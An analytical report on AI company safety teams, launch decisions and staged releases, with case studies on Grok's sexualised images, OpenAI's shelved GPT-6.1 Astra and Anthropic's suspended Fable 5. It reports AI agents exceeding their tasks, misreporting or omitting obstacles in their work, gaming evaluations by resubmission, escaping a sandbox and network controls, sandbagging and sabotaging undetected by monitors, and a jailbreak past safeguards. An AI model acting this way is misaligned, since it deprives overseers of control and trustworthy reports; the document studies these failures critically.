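Someone also has to supervise the agents. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even without cheating, automated research could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a company wrongly confident that its model is safe. A small team that hands most of its research to agents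 will have fewer people who might notice these mistakes.

Other tools automate parts of the same work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces named failures, such as sycophancy and political bias, with very little human help. Anthropic also developed "abstractive red-teaming", in which a program searches for categories of user questions that lead a model to depart from its intended character. This is closer to a search for unknown harms, because the company only has to describe how the model should behave, not list every way it could go wrong. But the program can't detect a harm that the description permits.

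A small team might gain most from a tool that Chen and colleagues only propose, which would build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. If it worked, it could greatly shorten the eight weeks each test takes in the example above, though someone would still have to find the first examples of the failure.

Large companies can also miss serious problems before release. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It then added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved without breaking the rules.

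### Outside help and narrower products

Outside testers can bring methods that a company's staff lack, but a careful review takes a lot of time. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers describe spending about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months, on a single argument, Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

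The reviewers spent four person-months on one claim about one kind of risk and found important weaknesses in it. DeepMind had assumed that to cause severe harm, an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers pointed out that a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything.

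Outside help also takes company staff time. The outside review of gpt-oss took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its tests. OpenAI's staff had to share their results and methods, consider each recommendation and explain why they had rejected some.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they report. It can attract many more people than a company could hire, and the company pays only for results. But the company's staff have to reproduce each fault and decide whether it is new. If a bounty brought in 1,000 reports a week and each took 15 minutes to check, checking them would take more than six full-time staff. The company also has to specify in advance which faults earn a payment. Bounties therefore work better for jailbreaks, where a tester can show a clear result, than for harms that develop over months. For example, users who gradually come to depend on a chatbot are unlikely to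 report their dependence as a fault.

A company can also reduce what its safety team has to cover by leaving features out. Nomi, which had seven staff, told eSafety that it did not let users upload their own images as the basis for a character's appearance. This removes one way to make sexual images of real people, the harm that Grok's image editing caused. The company also needs no grader to enforce the restriction.

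Narrowing a product can mean losing customers. After the inquiry, Character.AI removed chat from its under-18 service and Chub AI withdrew from Australia, according to eSafety. A company that doesn't offer open-ended chat to teenagers has far fewer conversations to test, provided its age checks work. None of the four companies had robust age checks during the period eSafety examined. This approach has limits for a general-purpose chatbot, whose main attraction is that people can use it for almost anything.

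### Months or days of testing

Ten people testing a model for six months can do 60 person-months of work. A company would need about 260 people to do the same amount in one week. Adding people can't speed up some work, such as following a group of users for a month or retesting a model after retraining.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that testers also had fewer resources. Testers had six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, which was then about to launch, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

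According to one source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers did not discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into the tests. A week of testing might have missed them. We can't tell whether testers could have found them sooner by starting with the right tests.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of finished models, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical.

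The reply about automation is convincing for tests that a computer can run alone. A thousand machines can do in an hour what takes one machine about six weeks. But Böhme and Falk's results suggest that the same machines would speed up the search for new faults far less. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests for biological misuse only on older, less capable models. Those tests are harder to automate because they required special data, extra model training and outside experts.

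Automated safety research may face a similar limit. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only 30 minutes of training. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers will need many long runs to check whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

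Reports since 2025 describe both delays and reorganisation at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had delayed model releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Heidecke left that summer. TNW quotes a note to employees about giving safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If safety staff do start earlier, the time between finishing a model and launching it will understate how long they have worked on it. But early work can't show how the finished model behaves, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that merging separate changes can create a new fault.

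### Counting safety staff

Companies count safety staff in very different ways. Kolter described a range of teams at OpenAI in his testimony, and *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) gives the total. The figures for companion apps come from the companies' answers to eSafety.

| Company | Date | Safety staff | Whom the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 200 | Teams for safeguards and evaluations, severe risks, alignment, model policy and investigations |
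| Character.AI | 30 September 2025 | 37 | 11 contract moderators, 5 employed moderators, 5 engineers who spend at least half their time on safety, and 16 others |
| Chai | 30 September 2025 | 6.5 | Moderators, and engineers who spend up to 40% of their time on safety |
| Nomi | 30 September 2025 | 0 | No dedicated staff, though some of its 7 employees' time goes on safety |
| Chub AI | 30 September 2025 | 0 | No dedicated staff |

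OpenAI has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and 200 safety employees, or about one for every six million users. That ratio is a poor guide to how many people test ChatGPT before a launch, because the 200 include people who train models, write policy or investigate misuse. Nearly half of Character.AI's 37 safety employees are moderators, who mainly deal with material that users have already seen or made. xAI reportedly had a safety team of only two or three people, which would be very small by either company's definition of safety staff.

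Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. OpenAI's 200 people would fill much of that plane, so Olson probably defined safety work more narrowly than Kolter did.

Reorganisations make staff numbers even harder to track over time, because a company can close a team without cutting staff, or keep a team's name while most of its members leave. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, and moved the work to other teams. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

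Departures can also affect one kind of safety work much more than another. Fortune (2024) reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that resignations had decimated the staff working on the dangers of future, more powerful AI. Losing those researchers would weaken OpenAI's preparation for such systems but might have little effect on whether anyone tested ChatGPT for flattery.

These counts don't measure how much harm a larger team prevents. eSafety states that staffing can affect how well a company deals with harmful material, but it did not measure the effect. Character.AI had the most safety staff of the four companies and some of the strongest safeguards. It red-teamed all its models and directed users to help when it detected self-harm. It was also the largest company, so its money and engineers may explain its safeguards as much as the size of its safety team does. Chai,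 with 6.5 safety staff, also said it red-teamed all its models.

Comparing the harms that companies record would be misleading. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 5,333 user reports about pornography, self-harm or the sexual exploitation of children, while Nomi confirmed four. Character.AI has many more users, but it also has moderators to check their reports, and a company that employs nobody to look for harm will tend to record less of it. To find out whether larger teams prevent harm, researchers would have to measure it the same way at every company, for example by running the same test conversations on every product. They would also have to allow for the possibility that companies with riskier products hire more safety staff.

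## Whether the safety team can stop a launch

A company can launch a product even if its safety team found a serious harm well before launch. A larger team can find more harms, but its authority to act on them depends on who makes the launch decision and who can overrule whom.

### Advice, sign-off and veto

If safety staff can only advise, they report their findings to the executive in charge of the launch, who decides what to do and can ignore them without giving a reason. The testers who felt uneasy about OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 were in this position.

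When a launch requires sign-off, a named person or committee must approve it before it can go ahead. The company then has to ask the safety team, which leaves a record of the answer. But if the team refuses, a more senior executive can approve the launch instead.

A safety team with a veto can stop a version of the product from launching, and nobody responsible for the launch can overrule it. A blocking evaluation stops the launch if the product fails, without anyone having to refuse, as long as nobody lowers the pass mark. But a veto gives the team little power if the chief executive can dismiss the person who uses it.

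Advice is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. After harm occurs, former employees may tell a journalist that the company ignored a warning. Nobody outside hears about the warnings that prevented harm, so the public record will overrepresent the ignored ones.

A sign-off is easier to check, because a company can publish the rule requiring it and the approver's job title, and a court or an auditor can ask for the signed record. The signature doesn't show how much time the approver had to review the results or whether they felt free to refuse.

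A published rule can show outsiders that a veto exists, but to know that it works, they need a case in which executives wanted to launch, safety staff refused and the launch did not happen. If nobody has used the veto, every proposed launch may have been safe, or the holder may not dare to use it. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed releases suggests that the committee can do more than advise. But if the product's managers also wanted those delays, the delays don't show whether the committee could have overruled them.

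### The warnings about Grok

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X when the events described here took place. Grok has its own account on X. Users can ask the account to alter a picture, and it posts the result for everyone to see.

The fullest account of what happened inside the two companies is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in The Washington Post. It is based on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some of them anonymous. Neither company responded to the newspaper's detailed questions.

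For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok.

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. X typically found child abuse images by comparing pictures with a database of known ones, and a newly edited picture would not automatically match any of them. The teams also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI.

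Some people at xAI had seen the problem too. From spring 2025, one person who worked on the image generator often came across requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users also complained publicly, and one post about it in June got more than 27 million views.

xAI could have found this harm with a small team and a simple method. If the 90% estimate is right, two test requests would have had a 99% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.1² = 0.99). The estimate is one person's impression, but even if Grok had complied only 10% of the time, 29 requests would have had a 95% chance.

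Meanwhile, the company was loosening its limits on sexual material. It had once told staff to skip such material when labelling Grok's outputs, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had changed that policy by the summer of 2025. Musk repeatedly promoted a new measure of success in meetings called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. That month xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account make an AI picture. Siddiqui and colleagues don't say why the three left, whether they had objected to the merger or whether they had any power to block it, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped it if they had stayed.

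### The estimate of three million images

On 31 December, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports these figures and two estimates of how many of the images were sexual.

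The higher estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit campaign group. It covers 29 December to 8 January. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children, figures given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the total, which was about 4.62 million before rounding:

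- sexualised images: 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- those that appear to show children: 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

With a random sample of this size, the larger figure has a 95% margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is based on 101 cases, so its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. This definition covers pictures that adults requested of themselves, and may well include the image of Musk in a bikini. The three million figure is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images. CCDH used AI to help classify the sample, and a spokesperson also called it "manually reviewed",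 according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both can be true if people checked the labels, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how many they checked.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the estimate came out. This dispute makes the newspaper's separate count useful. Its reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

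| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The newspaper's figure is lower partly because it counted only women and used a cautious method. Both counts are in the millions, and neither includes images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

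### What X and xAI said and changed

The first response was a post on the chatbot's own account: "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the post on 3 January. Grok writes posts on that account, so it is unclear whether anyone in charge approved this one.

A spokesperson for X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, since that includes children in swimwear. He also said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company would then fix the bug immediately. But Grok had put people in bikinis when users asked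 in plain words, without any hacking.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images and that the web version did this for free. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), people who didn't subscribe could still edit images.

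X made a more substantial change on 14 January, the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to stop Grok from generating such images wherever they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make the forbidden images in the Grok app.

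Removing the existing images was slower. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

xAI has since tried to recruit more people to its safety team. One of the jobs it advertised was to build models that detect abuse and threats to child safety, which X's database of known images could not do for new ones.

### Whether a larger team would have prevented it

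Two or three people are very few for a chatbot as widely used as Grok, but the image scandal is weak evidence that the team's size was the problem. The team had a different job, and other staff had already found the risk and reported it to management several times.

The harm was also common. One reviewer checking 200 of Grok's images a day during the first week of January would have seen about 130 sexualised images daily, and about one that appeared to show a child. This made the harm much easier to find than one that occurs 1 in 100,000 times.

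More staff could have helped build a filter for new images, and a larger xAI team might have had someone assigned to take calls from X. But X got Grok to refuse most bikini requests within about two weeks of Musk's post, so it could probably have done the same before the merger. Postponing the merger until the filter was ready would have required almost no safety staff.

Staffing and authority are related because the same management decides both. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays a former employee's claim, from an interview in The Verge, that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and saw safety measures as censorship. The source was anonymous and had left the company, so the claim needs some caution, but it fits the change in xAI's policy on sexual material. If it is true, the small team and the ignored warnings had the same cause.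 Ten more safety staff who could only advise would probably have given more warnings without changing the launch.

Management also had commercial reasons to go ahead. Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues took from the research firm Sensor Tower. On 6 January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history. An A/B test of image editing would very likely have favoured the feature, because it would have measured how much people enjoyed making the pictures. It would have missed the effect on the women pictured unless they happened to be in the test group.

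We still don't know what authority anyone at xAI had in December. Perhaps nobody had to approve the merger on safety grounds, or perhaps someone had to and either approved it or was overruled. These possibilities would look the same from outside but call for different remedies.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

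GPT-6.1 Astra had two main faults, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

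Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. This improvement may help explain the first fault, because an agent that works harder to get past obstacles may also try to get past a limit that it ought to respect. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline.

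In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it meant this, but doesn't show that the safety team has a veto. The news reports attribute the decision to the company without saying who made it. Jain's public explanation is consistent with a veto, a refused sign-off, or advice that Sam Altman chose to accept.

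This was also an easier decision than the one about Grok's image editing. Grok's users enjoyed the pictures, and the harm fell on other people. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is bad for the paying customer, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it waited. Holding the agent back still had a downside, since OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, but the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do with a harmful feature that its users loved.

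The timing would also have made a launch very hard to defend, whatever authority the safety team had. OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. On 20 September another agent, in training and supposedly offline, got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but Astra was also known to overstep its limits and would have launched a few weeks later.

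### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same fault

OpenAI kept another model from the 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published safety documentation for it on 26 October in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them.

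OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what had happened in its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have kept part of that fault. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

One possible innocent explanation is that the decline was much smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra. Another is that leaving out an obstacle is less serious than giving false accounts, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI may also have accepted a similar fault the second time because the model was better in other ways, or because it didn't want another delay. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the score OpenAI required for a launch, to tell these explanations apart.

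It also matters whether the required score is fixed or depends on the previous model. Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra's results as worse than its predecessor's, which suggests that the predecessor was at least part of the standard. A standard based on the previous model stops a company from launching a clearly worse one, but it accepts whatever faults the previous model has. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, had many faults. For example, Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. thezvi argues that only matching the old scores means losing ground, because over time evaluations are likely to become more misleading and the challenge harder.

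## Releasing in stages and learning from public use

OpenAI argues that some faults appear only when people use a model, so a company should release models early, watch them closely and correct what goes wrong. It calls this iterative deployment. The argument is attractive for a small safety team because the team doesn't have to find every fault before launch if some can safely be found through public use.

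### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. On that assumption, every model deserved more caution than its abilities seemed to justify, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful models, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An earlier OpenAI statement argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

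The case for releasing in stages depends on three claims: tests can't anticipate every harm, real use reveals what the tests missed, and a small early release does less harm than a large late one. OpenAI's 2026 trial of a model on its own staff fits all three fairly well.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that keeps them away from outside systems, but the new one often looked for a way around them. In one evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted the results on GitHub.

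OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions and added monitoring. When it replayed some of the tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

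The users in this case worked at OpenAI and were much better placed to notice misbehaviour than people who turn to a chatbot for company or advice.

### Harms that a small release can't contain

Tests will always miss something, but people had foreseen many of the harms that reach the public, including GPT-4o's sycophancy and Grok's image editing. Iterative deployment is a reason to accept the faults that remain after careful testing, but not to let the public find a fault that 29 test conversations would probably have shown.

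A limited release also helps less when the damage is permanent. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from an Anthropic model. The leaked method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but a company couldn't recall instructions for making a weapon either, or a sexual image that thousands of people had copied.

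OpenAI treats harms differently according to their severity. After the GPT-4o rollback, it wrote that it tests extensively before launch for the frontier risks it knows of, and that real use helps it spot subtler problems such as changes in tone. If a model becomes too risky for general release, OpenAI says it may give access only to trusted users, or release only tools that the model has developed. Dividing harms this way makes sense for biological weapons but works badly for emotional harms, because a change of tone that seems subtle to a tester can still contribute to a death.

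Some of the people at risk never use the product. xAI could have limited Grok's image editing to 1% of accounts, but those accounts could still have edited pictures of anyone. The women in the pictures got nothing from the feature and couldn't protect themselves by avoiding it. Even testing before launch can harm outsiders, as when agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

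Users may not know that they are taking part in a trial. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The opt-in "alpha" phase it later planned would solve this for adults, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts who know more about AI than most users do. Children can't meaningfully agree to take part. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) points out that they can't reliably judge that a chatbot makes mistakes and serves a company's commercial interests.

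Defenders of early release can reply that waiting also harms people, because they keep using the old model while the company tests the new one. Outside psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, so another six months of tests would have left people with the worse model for longer. This is a good argument for launching an improved version of an existing product, but it's much weaker for a new feature such as image editing in X, since nobody was in danger without it.

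Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Tests before a launch can hardly ever prove that a rare harm will occur or rule it out, so a rule requiring proof of danger would allow almost every launch and one requiring proof of safety would forbid almost every launch. A workable rule has to specify how much harm is acceptable while the evidence is still coming in.

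### How many cases occur before a fix

The amount of harm depends on how widely the company releases the product and how quickly it corrects a fault. If *N* is the number of conversations a day, *p* the harm rate and *T* the number of days until the company has corrected the product, then:

cases before a fix = N × p × T

A product with a billion conversations a day and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have 10,000 cases of harm a day. If the company first released it to 1% of users, there would be 100 a day. OpenAI took about five days from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to the end of the rollback. A fault that lasted as long would cause about 50,000 cases in a full release and 500 in a 1% stage.

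The comparison assumes that the company would notice the fault equally fast in both, which is unlikely. Suppose that it hears about a share *r* of the cases and needs *k* reports before it acts. It will then need about k/r cases to notice the fault, however many people have the product. If correcting the fault takes another *F* days:

total cases ≈ k/r + N × p × F

Keeping a release stage small greatly reduces the number of people harmed while the company works on a correction, but it doesn't reduce the number harmed before the company notices the problem.

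Suppose users report 1% of cases, the company acts after 20 reports, and a correction takes two days. The table compares three ways of launching.

| | Everyone at once | 1% of users until the company notices | 1% of users for a week, then everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | about 5 hours | 20 days | about 7 days and 3 hours |
| Cases before it notices | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases during the correction | 20,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
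| Total | 22,000 | 2,200 | 22,000 |

The 20-day stage prevents nine-tenths of the harm. The one-week stage prevents none, because the company would expect only about seven reports in that time, too few to make it act, and would go on to release the fault to everyone. In practice users take time to report a problem, and each extra day of delay adds 10,000 cases to a full release but only 100 to a 1% stage, so an immediate full release is worse than the table shows.

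A company can also reduce harm by recognising a larger share of cases. If it hears about 10% of cases instead of 1%, it will notice the fault after 200 cases instead of 2,000, and the 1% stage will take two days instead of 20. Acting on fewer reports has a similar effect but causes more false alarms.

If the company measures the wrong thing, *r* is zero and no stage is long enough to reveal the problem. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update had this flaw, and running it longer would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

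The formula also counts every case equally. That is reasonable for bad advice about cough medicine, but a single successful attack on a power grid could do more damage than all the other cases combined. For harms like that, a company has to limit what the product can do, because limiting the number of users is not enough.

### GPT-6 Astra's staged release

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra at first and which of its abilities they could use. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the launch, explains that the company did this because it had concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests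 in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI still needed other safeguards for the rest.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first stage was meant to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities. This gave defenders a head start over attackers, but it was not designed to find unforeseen harms among ordinary users, and cybersecurity firms would have been a poor sample for that.

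The head start lasted only a day before Astra began reaching Business customers and those on the more expensive Pro plans, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Even that delay annoyed paying ChatGPT customers who couldn't use the new model. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI reset customers' usage limits as compensation. If a one-day delay leads to a public apology, a safety team would find it hard to persuade the rest of the company to accept a 20-day stage.

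The limit on abilities was more substantial. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue were to follow. Everyone else got a version with stricter safeguards. This protects people who never use ChatGPT, because an attacker who gets Astra on the first day still has to get past those safeguards.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's work for customers whenever the model uses tools. Classifiers check its reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action, while a task running through the developer interface stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It also reported that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could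 underperform on purpose without being detected, and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

Later launches had short stages too. When GPT-6 came to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October, free users got it a day after paying users, according to The Free Press Journal. At the reporting rate in the table, a 1% stage lasting one day would produce one report.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Sol reached the Chat tab about a week later (TechRadar, *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*). That gap was useful for seeing how Sol handled spreadsheets and code, but less so for seeing how it handled conversations about personal matters such as marriage, which mostly happen in the Chat tab.

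### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic also divided a launch by ability, releasing one underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Anthropic switched both off for everyone three days later.

The immediate cause was an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order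 an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only that the model identified vulnerabilities.

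Anthropic argues that the technique revealed nothing dangerous. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything harmful. It says the Amazon technique got only into this safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's reasoning is not public, but outsiders can check the comparison with other models.

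Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Outsiders found a weakness within days, and Anthropic withdrew the model, fixed the fault and restored access in less than three weeks. Supporters of iterative deployment could cite that speed, but the case is weak evidence that public use reveals unforeseen harms. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks, and it knew of no harm that this one had caused. The researchers who found it were testing the safeguards, which they could have done before the launch if they had had access. Government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's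 own staff had spent thousands of hours on such tests before the launch.

The case also shows what happens when a company and a government have not agreed in advance on how serious a fault must be to justify a recall. Anthropic wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would essentially halt all new launches by frontier developers. It has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to propose a scale that rates jailbreaks on how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

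Williams and Scurrell complain that no independent evaluator could contest the decisions to launch, suspend and restore the models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. But the centre was not independent, because it is part of the government that issued the order.

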